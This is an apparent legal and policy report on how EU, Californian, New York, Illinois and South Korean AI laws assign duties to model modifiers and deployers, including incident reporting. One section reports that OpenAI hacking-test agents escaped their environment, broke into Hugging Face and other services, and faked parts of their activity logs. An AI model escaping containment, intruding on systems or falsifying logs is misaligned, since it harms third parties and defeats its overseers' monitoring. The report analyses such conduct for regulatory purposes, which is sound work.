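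The European Commission uses compute anyway because a firm can usually estimate it without testing the model, and because the rule has to work for many firms. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* pointed out that many EU businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. The Commission also expects a modification that exceeds the compute threshold to be large enough that regulators and downstream firms would want documentation of it, and to involve enough new data for the copyright rules to matter.

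These reasons are sound for the documentation and copyright duties. Nobody would learn much from a public summary of 6,000 customer-service conversations, and thousands of firms would have to write one.

For the systemic-risk duties, the Commission argues that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effect of smaller ones and should cover them in its own assessment. This is right for some changes, such as removing a model's refusals. Every developer of an open model knows that someone will do this, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with this in mind before releasing it. Making each person who removes the refusals the model's legal provider would add little, especially as many are anonymous.

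The argument is weaker for changes that depend on something only the modifier has. Fine-tuning on the drug company's private laboratory records might make the model much better at chemistry with a small fraction of the original compute. The developer might consider this possibility in general, but it couldn't measure the effect without the records. The drug company could measure it, but the one-third test doesn't require it to.

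The AI Office may be able to act against a small but dangerous change even under the current guidelines, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying principle includes any significant change in systemic risk. A firm that deliberately removed the safeguards from a systemic-risk model would seem to qualify. But the firm could reasonably argue that it had relied on the only number the Commission gave it. The Commission says explicitly that a model below the 10^23 threshold can still count as a general-purpose model in exceptional cases, but it doesn't state a similar exception for modifiers.

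### Testing behavior instead of compute

Another approach is to compare how the original and modified models behave. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. It is an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and does not represent the Commission's position.

Their preferred method scores both models' abilities in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

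d = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

If a model's scores went from 4, 4, 3 and 3 to 5, 4, 3 and 2, the differences would add up to a distance of 2. Regulators could treat the altered model as new if the distance exceeded some threshold. A practical advantage of adding the differences, rather than looking only at the largest one, is that several small changes in the same direction come to the same total as one large change, so a firm gains nothing by training in stages.

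A second method looks at individual answers. Both models take the same multiple-choice tests, and a formula measures how much more often they agree than chance would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. If that is 60% and the two versions actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. Identical, fully confident models score 1, and independent models score 0. The full calculation uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice. It can detect a narrow change, such as different answers about chemistry, but the score depends heavily on which tests the regulator chooses.

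The Commission's principle concerns what a model can do and how risky it is, and both methods get closer to measuring that than compute does. But the preferred method could miss the case that critics of the one-third test worry about most. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may be as good at reasoning and chemistry as before, so its ability scores would barely change. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest scoring tendencies as well but leave that to future work.

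The study also leaves policymakers to set the threshold and acknowledges that testing may be "moderately burdensome". A firm would have to pay for the tests before it knew whether it had any duties, including a duty to test. The cost would be a small part of the drug company's large project, but a retailer that fine-tuned a chatbot on its returns policy could spend more on the tests than on the training.

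To reduce the cost, the study proposes looking for cheap measurements that predict changes in behavior. Researchers would systematically vary one common technique across several models and measure the changes in ability. In one suggested experiment, they would store the weights of three older models at 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision and measure how much ability each model loses. If precision reliably predicted the loss, regulators could set a precision threshold and firms wouldn't need to run the full tests.

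Compute is one possible predictor of how a modified model will behave, along with cost, the amount and variety of data, and how far the weights moved. But according to the study, different training methods produce different results with the same compute, and adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. A single threshold for every kind of change is therefore unlikely to predict behavior well.

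### Compute combined with a risk check

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a second way for a firm to become a provider. Every firm that modifies a model would carry out a short, structured check of what could go wrong, which they call consequence scanning. The check comes from an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. If the check found a major risk from the change, the firm would be a provider regardless of how much compute it used. It would have only the ordinary provider duties unless the change affected systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties would apply.

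They work through several cases:

- Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concern, so the firm stays exempt unless it crosses the compute line.
- Fine-tuning on news reports that name people accused of crimes could lead the model to accuse someone falsely. The firm would become a provider with the ordinary duties.
- Training a chatbot on human feedback that ignores psychological warning signs could lead it to give suicidal users harmful advice. The firm would typically become a provider.
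- Changing the weights to disable refusals would make the firm a provider if the check found any major increase in risk.

This check works better than compute or ability scores alone for dangerous changes that take little compute. Most firms could finish it quickly, and a firm that had removed a model's safeguards could no longer use its low compute as an excuse. The check would also have flagged the firm that trained its chatbot on 4chan.

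The main weakness of a check based on the data and the intended use is that a firm can find only the risks it thinks to look for. A company that fine-tuned a model on old code without noticing its flaws would probably conclude that the risk was low. Hacker and Holweg argue against relying on compute because small training jobs can have unexpected effects, but this check could miss those effects too. Only testing the finished model would be likely to reveal them.

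Firms would also judge themselves against a vague standard, and they would have a strong interest in finding no "major" risk. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing worked examples. Even then, two careful firms could reach different answers about the same change, which can't easily happen with a numerical threshold.

The check would also apply to changes outside the model, such as new instructions or a connected document collection. Hacker and Holweg wouldn't normally count these, but they make an exception for potentially catastrophic cases, such as a model connected to a nuclear regulator's files. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the model as unchanged by prompts and tools, which seems the better view here. The danger comes from the finished product, so a duty to test that product would address it more directly than making the firm a model provider.

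A firm whose fine-tuning falls below the Commission's one-third compute threshold can still be liable for the harm it causes. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, a firm counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should use the same definition of a substantial change as under the AI Act. If courts did so and adopted the Commission's threshold, a firm that used little compute to remove a model's safeguards might escape this liability, although ordinary negligence law would still apply. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data.

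The Commission could fix the clearest problem without adopting either proposal in full. It could keep the one-third compute threshold for ordinary changes and state that deliberately removing a systemic-risk model's safeguards is a significant change in risk, however little compute it takes. Its existing principle seems broad enough for this, so it would probably need to revise the guidelines but not the Act. Accidental damage to safeguards would remain harder to deal with, because the firm responsible often wouldn't know about it.

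## Duties under United States and South Korean law

Congress hasn't passed a safety law for frontier models, so most duties in the United States come from the states. California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. Like the EU's model rules, these laws apply to the company that trained the model, but they have no separate rules for products. A firm that only deploys another firm's model therefore has no duties under them. South Korea's law places duties on both the firm that trains a model and the firm that deploys it.

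### What California requires of developers

SB 53 uses training compute to determine which models it covers and revenue to determine the extent of their developers' duties. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any source, so a drug company that trained a frontier model could count as a large frontier developer because of its drug sales.

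Every frontier developer must:

- publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- let employees who work on these risks warn the authorities without retaliation.

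A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and review it every year;
- summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report, including their results and how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

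A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

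None of this applies to the software company that sells banks a coding assistant built on GPT-6 Astra, however many people use the assistant, because the company hasn't trained a frontier model. It also doesn't apply to Amazon as a seller of Astra on Bedrock. Amazon might be a frontier developer because of its own model, but its duties would then concern that model. *California's SB 53* (Glassman) describes the law as targeting any company with revenue above $500 million that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys a frontier model". This seems wrong for companies that only deploy, because the statutory definition covers only training.

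Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets someone outside the company use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. OpenAI therefore deployed Astra when it supplied the model to Amazon, whether or not anyone had bought it there yet.

Supplying a model mainly so that someone else can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. This exception could matter for Siri. If Google trained a frontier model and gave it to Apple to finish, Google could argue that it hadn't deployed the model, while Apple would owe a transparency report only if it was itself a frontier developer. Neither company has disclosed whether any of the Siri models was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

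A large developer's framework must address other firms' products to some extent, because catastrophic risk includes risk from the developer's deployment of the model. But the law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. A host that keeps a copy of the weights has no matching duty, so the developer has to require that protection by contract.

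### Adding up compute across two firms

California's SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The EU's one-third test instead compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used to train the original model. The same fine-tuning job can therefore cross one threshold but not the other.

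| Original compute (FLOP) | Added by another firm | Addition as share of original | Total | Frontier model in California? | New model provider in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 22% | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | 4.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 40% | 2.1 × 10^26 | Yes, and it already was | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^20 | 0.00005% | Just over 2 × 10^26 | Yes, and it already was | No |

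If the original model took C operations to train, a modification crosses the EU threshold when it uses more than C/3 operations and the Californian threshold when it uses more than 10^26 − C. These amounts are equal when C is 7.5 × 10^25. A modifier reaches the EU threshold first if C is smaller than that, and the Californian threshold first if C is larger.

California adds up the computation used to train a model, so two firms cannot keep the model outside the law by dividing the training between them, at least if the law applies to one of them once the total passes 10^26 operations. The European Commission's draft guidelines contained a rule with the same effect, but the Commission dropped it.

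It is unclear whether SB 53 applies to either firm. The finished model in the first row of the table is a frontier model, but the definition of a frontier developer also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. If this means the person's own compute, the firm that fine-tuned the model isn't a frontier developer, because it used only 2 × 10^25 operations. The original developer used 9 × 10^25, so this model wouldn't make the original developer one either. Neither firm would then have to publish a transparency report for the model or report an accident involving it.

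Alternatively, the definition could be read to let the fine-tuner count the original developer's compute as its own. It refers to the law's "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the rule for adding up the compute used in training and later changes. On this reading, the firm in the first row is a frontier developer, which seems to be the result the rule is meant to produce.

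But this reading has an absurd result in the last row. A retailer that fine-tuned a frontier model on a few thousand customer-service conversations would also inherit more than 10^26 operations, and would have to write a frontier safety framework if its sales were above $500 million. The Legislature said it didn't want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier, which counts against this reading, though a retailer with sales that high isn't small. A court might exclude trivial changes by relying on the word "material", which the law doesn't define.

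It would make more sense to cover a fine-tuner only if its own work took the model over the threshold, or if it used a large amount of compute on a model already above it. SB 53 contains neither rule. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A California State Assembly analysis of that bill explains that fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created another covered model. The version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. The retailer would plainly have been exempt under SB 1047.

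Legal commentaries help to classify the model but not to identify the responsible firm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* treats the threshold as cumulative over training and later modifications, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes it similarly.

Compute is also harder to count when more than one firm modifies a model. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and two others in turn add 6 × 10^24 each. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, just over SB 53's threshold of 10^26. But SB 53 counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which could mean that the last firm counts only the original run and its own addition. That comes to 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

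A modifier also may not know how much compute the original developer used. The EU has a fixed fallback threshold for this case, but California doesn't. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose the figure, even in a transparency report.

Few firms other than the original developers currently train models on this scale, so the uncertainty mainly affects large AI companies that build on one another's models. California may also clarify the definitions. Its Department of Technology must recommend any updates by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether a company could tell before training if the law would apply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, also treats the choice of which companies to cover as an open design question.

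### Capable models below the threshold

The 10^26 threshold also excludes many leading models that no one but their developer has modified. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that this figure includes post-training, which SB 53 also counts. Another user replied that the statement was consistent with the Mythos and Fable models being above the threshold.

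A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained one model above the threshold, and the definition sets no time limit. If Anthropic has done so, it is also a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million. But most of the duties apply to particular models.

| Duty | What it covers | Applies to a Claude model below 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's frontier models | No |
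| Transparency report | Each new or substantially modified frontier model | No |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | The company's frontier models | No |
| Incident reports | The company's frontier models | No, but the law encourages them |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The company's frontier models | No |
| Whistleblower protection | All the company's general-purpose models | Yes |

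The last row differs because the whistleblower chapter has its own definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to foundation models, the law's term for general-purpose models of any size. The law would protect an Anthropic employee who works on these risks and warns the state about a model below the threshold, even though Anthropic didn't have to publish a report on that model.

A bank choosing a Claude model for its own product can't assume that California requires a risk summary for that model. The requirement applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders can't easily tell which models exceed that threshold, and Kaplan notes that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. The bank may get the information anyway, because Anthropic's own policy commits it to covering every publicly deployed model. A less careful developer with equally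 capable models could stay below the threshold and have no duties under the California law.

SB 53 also lets developers decide when a change to a model above the compute threshold is substantial enough to require new disclosures, though their framework must explain how they decide. The law does not address versions that customers create through a developer's fine-tuning service, so whether such a version gets a report may depend on the developer's own criteria.

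### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended act closely resembles SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments replaced a compute test for large developers with a revenue test, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as a narrowing. Illinois followed with its own law on July 6, 2026.

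| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Who has duties | Firms that trained a frontier model | Firms that trained a frontier model | Mainly developers of frontier models |
| Test for large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue | Revenue above $500 million |
| Main addition to California's rules | – | A new state office to receive reports | A yearly independent audit |

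*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, says the New York law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The duties fall on whoever trained the model, even if another company deploys it there. If a Manhattan bank puts Astra in an app, the launch helps bring Astra within the law, but OpenAI, not the bank, has to comply. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before the amendment, also notes that the act doesn't regulate deployers as a separate class.

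Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's terms for signing the original act, which address models that another firm has changed. Under those terms, if an unaffiliated third party has modified a frontier model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This is a fair concession to a company that can't see what its customer did, but it also implies that the developer may still be the one reporting, even though the modifier knows more.

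Starting January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a framework on ten topics (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The core requirements are otherwise much like those of the other two states, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as a significant further step. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act. The act doesn't require anyone to test another firm's finished product, so the Manhattan bank would learn little about its own app from a clean audit of OpenAI.

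Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also says the law applies primarily to developers. So three states will soon regulate the same few companies in similar ways, and a deploying firm takes on no duties by operating in all three.

California may eventually go further. Pressure for a stronger law has grown since OpenAI's agents hacked another organization in 2026, an incident that SB 53 didn't cover (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In November the state published recommendations for mandatory standards, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, but these aren't law. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), is inconsistent about who would have to comply. It refers in one place to standards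 for "all AI developers" and in another to standards that "all AI companies must follow". The second wording could include the coding-assistant company.

An emergency shutdown would almost have to involve the firms that deploy the model, because an order addressed only to OpenAI might not reach the copy of Astra on Bedrock.

### Federal bills and early government access

Congress could replace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer. But in September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited "inaction by Congress", and in a November announcement the state complained that there was still no meaningful federal oversight.

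Two Senate bills from September 2025 would treat deploying firms differently. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing program. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers and some deployers over harm from defective AI systems. The deployers covered are chiefly those that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. Each bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

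President Trump's administration has tried to discourage state regulation. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it told agencies to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions a later executive order with a similar aim. Neither measure repealed a state law or gave deploying firms a federal safety duty.

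The executive order of June 2026 is closer to a safety rule. It called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

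The framework concerns the release of new models, which is normally the developer's decision. A company that adds an already released model to its product therefore seems to have nothing to submit. It is less clear how the framework applies when a deploying firm has heavily fine-tuned a model, or when a developer has built one for a single client. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so these companies have little guidance.

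Deploying firms still bear some of the consequences. They can't launch a product on a model the developer has delayed, and they may lose a model they already use, as they did when Anthropic withdrew its two models in June.

### South Korea's two kinds of AI business

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, explicitly covers deploying firms. An "AI business operator" under the Act is either a developer, which creates AI and provides it to others, or a firm that uses a developer's AI to offer its own product or service. The coding-assistant company would be the second kind if it sold its product in South Korea. A bank that only gave the assistant to its engineers would be a user, without an operator's duties.

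Most of the act's duties apply to both kinds of operator. An operator must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI, and must label what the AI generates. For a high-impact system, such as one that helps decide who gets a loan, the operator must also have a risk management plan, human oversight and records of its safety measures. These duties resemble the EU's rules for systems more than they resemble anything in SB 53.

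The act doesn't always require both firms to do the same work. Under the draft decree the government published in November 2025, a business using a high-impact system could rely on measures the developer had already taken, provided it didn't significantly change the system's functions. This division is sensible because the developer does the work once for all its customers, and only a customer that changes the system has to do its own.

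The act has a separate safety duty for systems trained with very large amounts of compute. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Because the act places this duty on AI business operators in general, its wording seems to cover a firm that builds a product on another company's model, but it doesn't specify how the two firms should share the work. The coding-assistant company could watch for incidents among its users, but it couldn't do much of the risk assessment without the developer's help.

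South Korea's law therefore covers firms that California's leaves out, but its penalties are small. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A large software company would probably worry more about losing its Korean customers than about the fine.

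## Who must report an incident, to whom and when

South Korea requires the operators of the largest AI systems to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The EU's AI Act and the American state laws also require reports to the authorities, but mainly from the firm that trained the model. A deploying firm that learns a criminal has used its product usually has no duty under these laws to tell a regulator or the developer.

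### What counts as an incident

The EU's term is "serious incident". The Act's definition, as given in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
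- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's term is "critical safety incident". SB 53 recognizes four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
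- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

The Future of Privacy Forum's summary says that a loss of control is also reportable if it causes major property damage, but the statute mentions only death and bodily injury.

The two definitions overlap only partly. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on a frontier model, and the chatbot tells a customer that two medicines are safe together when they aren't. If the customer dies, this is a serious incident in the EU, because an AI system has indirectly led to a death. It isn't a critical safety incident in California, because one death is far below the catastrophic risk threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and a wrong answer isn't a loss of control in any ordinary sense.

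California may require a report if an AI agent secretly disables its developer's monitoring during routine work, even if the agent has harmed nobody. The same event probably wouldn't meet the EU's definition of a reportable incident, which requires actual harm.

The EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention hacking, so a break-in counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

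### The duties and their deadlines

| Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU providers of models with systemic risk (Article 55) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Yes |
| EU providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a critical infrastructure failure | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
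| EU deployers of high-risk systems (Article 26(5)) | The system's provider first, then any importer or distributor and the national authority | Immediately | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Frontier developers in California | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
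| Frontier developers in New York | A new state office | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |

Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline. Fischer and Presta describe the New York and Illinois definitions as essentially the same as California's, so these states will get reports sooner than California but probably not about many more events.

The EU's Code of Practice gives the most detailed deadlines for models. Its signatories, according to the unofficial copy in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The time allowed depends on the harm:

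- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must report if there is a reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm, even without proof. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission takes the same position in connection with its reporting template.

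The table has no row for a firm that hosts another firm's model or puts it into an ordinary product, as Microsoft does when Copilot uses Claude.

### How OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was clearly the responsible firm because it had trained the models and was running them itself, but it was less clear whom it had to tell about the incident.

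OpenAI's technical report and other accounts give this sequence:

- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It had gone to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
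- **July 19:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity connected with one of its hacking tests.
- **July 20:** OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service. When they contacted Hugging Face, the two companies' evidence matched, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved.
- **July 21:** OpenAI told the public in a blog post.
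- **July 28:** In an update to that post, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners.

The break-in had ended on July 13, so a deadline that runs from the developer's awareness would have started a week later.

In *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a European Commission official says on July 31 that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before these became public. If that is right, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of connecting its agents to the break-in, well within the Code's five-day limit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* also confirms that OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office, but does not give the date.

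Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post". Gao reports that Benifei also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. He and the official could both be right, because they work for different institutions and the Act doesn't require a developer to inform Parliament or the public.

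According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the matter as the first test of whether the EU will enforce its rules. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this case, as Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

One reason for doubt is that the hack didn't clearly cause any of the harms in the EU's definition. Another is that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably covers the case. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports uncertainty about how it applies once a model escapes a closed test and attacks real systems. The exemption also fits only one of the two models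 well, since the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, seems to have been released already.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI also had reason to report because it has signed the Code, and the promise it made there covers a model's entire lifecycle, which should include testing.

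California officials took a narrower view of SB 53. At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. The agents hadn't injured anyone, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion. The closest category of reportable incident is deception of the developer, since METR and its research partner found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception only in a test designed to bring it out, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. A report might therefore have been due if the deception also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

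OpenAI hasn't formally reported every incident of this kind to the EU. Euractiv found that it filed no report after its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, or after they used a German-language website as a message board. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says it did file one about the website. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty fairly narrowly.

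These laws also don't require a developer to tell the victim. When an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare system's statistics portal, the company waited a month to inform the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologized.

### A cyberattack through another firm's product

Reporting is harder when the model is inside another firm's product. Suppose a software company sells a coding assistant in Europe and the United States that uses a frontier model through the developer's API. The model counts as having systemic risk under EU law and as a frontier model under California law, and its developer has signed the Code. One Monday, a criminal logs in to the assistant with a customer's stolen password and uses it to start preparing an attack on a group of Belgian hospitals.

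| Hour | What happens | Who knows about it | Duty to report under AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The criminal asks for the attack code in small, harmless-looking pieces | Nobody, though both firms' logs contain the requests | None |
| 9 | The software company's system flags unusual activity on the account | The software company, if anyone reads the alert | None |
| 20 | The attack locks the hospitals' records, and they turn ambulances away | The hospitals, which don't know that the attacker used AI | None |
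| 26 | A patient dies after a long ambulance ride | The hospitals | None yet, because the developer doesn't know |
| 70 | Police find the attacker's server, with answers from the assistant on it, and call the software company | Police and the software company | None |
| 74 | The software company finds the conversations in its logs and tells the developer | Police and both firms | The developer's time starts to run in the EU |
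| 194 | Five days have passed since the developer found out | | The developer's first report is due |

The hospitals see the attack first. Other EU laws require them to send an early warning about a serious cyberattack within 24 hours and to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours. But those reports go to cybersecurity and data protection authorities, and the hospitals can't mention an AI model they don't know about.

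Both firms have logs, but the software company's are more useful because they identify the account and show the whole conversation. The developer may have only a code for the user. Its filters passed each request because none looked dangerous on its own.

Only the developer has to report the model's part in the attack. In the EU, the death makes this a serious incident if the assistant contributed to it, even indirectly. The Code allows 10 days to report a death but five to report a cyberattack, so the first report is due at hour 194. If the attack had irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the report would be due at hour 122. A reasonable likelihood that the model contributed is enough to require a report, even if the developer argues that the criminal could have written the code without help.

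California would probably get no report, even if the attack caused more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack is a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a criminal directed every step. If the criminal had told an AI agent to attack the hospitals and left it to work alone, the developer might have to report the attack, but only if it also passed the threshold for casualties or damage.

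If the software company doesn't tell the developer, it breaks neither the AI Act nor SB 53, although its contract may require notice. Data protection law might make it report the stolen password, but not the model's role. The developer's time to report doesn't start until it hears from the police, reads about the case or finds the pattern in its own logs. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the relevant logs for about 30 days. If the police took six weeks to trace the code, a developer with the same policy might have deleted its evidence before learning that it had to report. Under zero data retention, it would have no stored conversations to check.

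A third firm is involved when a company accesses the model through a cloud host. If the software company used Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon might hold the most complete record outside the software company without having to report its contents.

The software company would have more duties if its product were high-risk and the high-risk rules already applied. For example, if it sold a program that ranks emergency patients and a fault in the program led to a death, the company itself would have to report the incident to the Belgian authority. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the time limit for reporting starts once a provider knows of the incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The company could send an incomplete report first. A hospital using the program would also have to tell the company about the incident immediately.

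### The same attack with a downloaded model

If the software company had downloaded the model's weights, fine-tuned the model on examples of security flaws and run it on its own servers, the first 70 hours would have looked much the same to the hospitals and the police. But the software company would have had the only logs, if it kept any, and no outside filter would have checked the requests.

At hour 74, the company knows that its version of the model helped the attacker. It has to report this only if its fine-tuning crossed the Commission's one-third compute threshold. In that case, it must report "without undue delay", or within the Code's deadlines if it has signed the Code.

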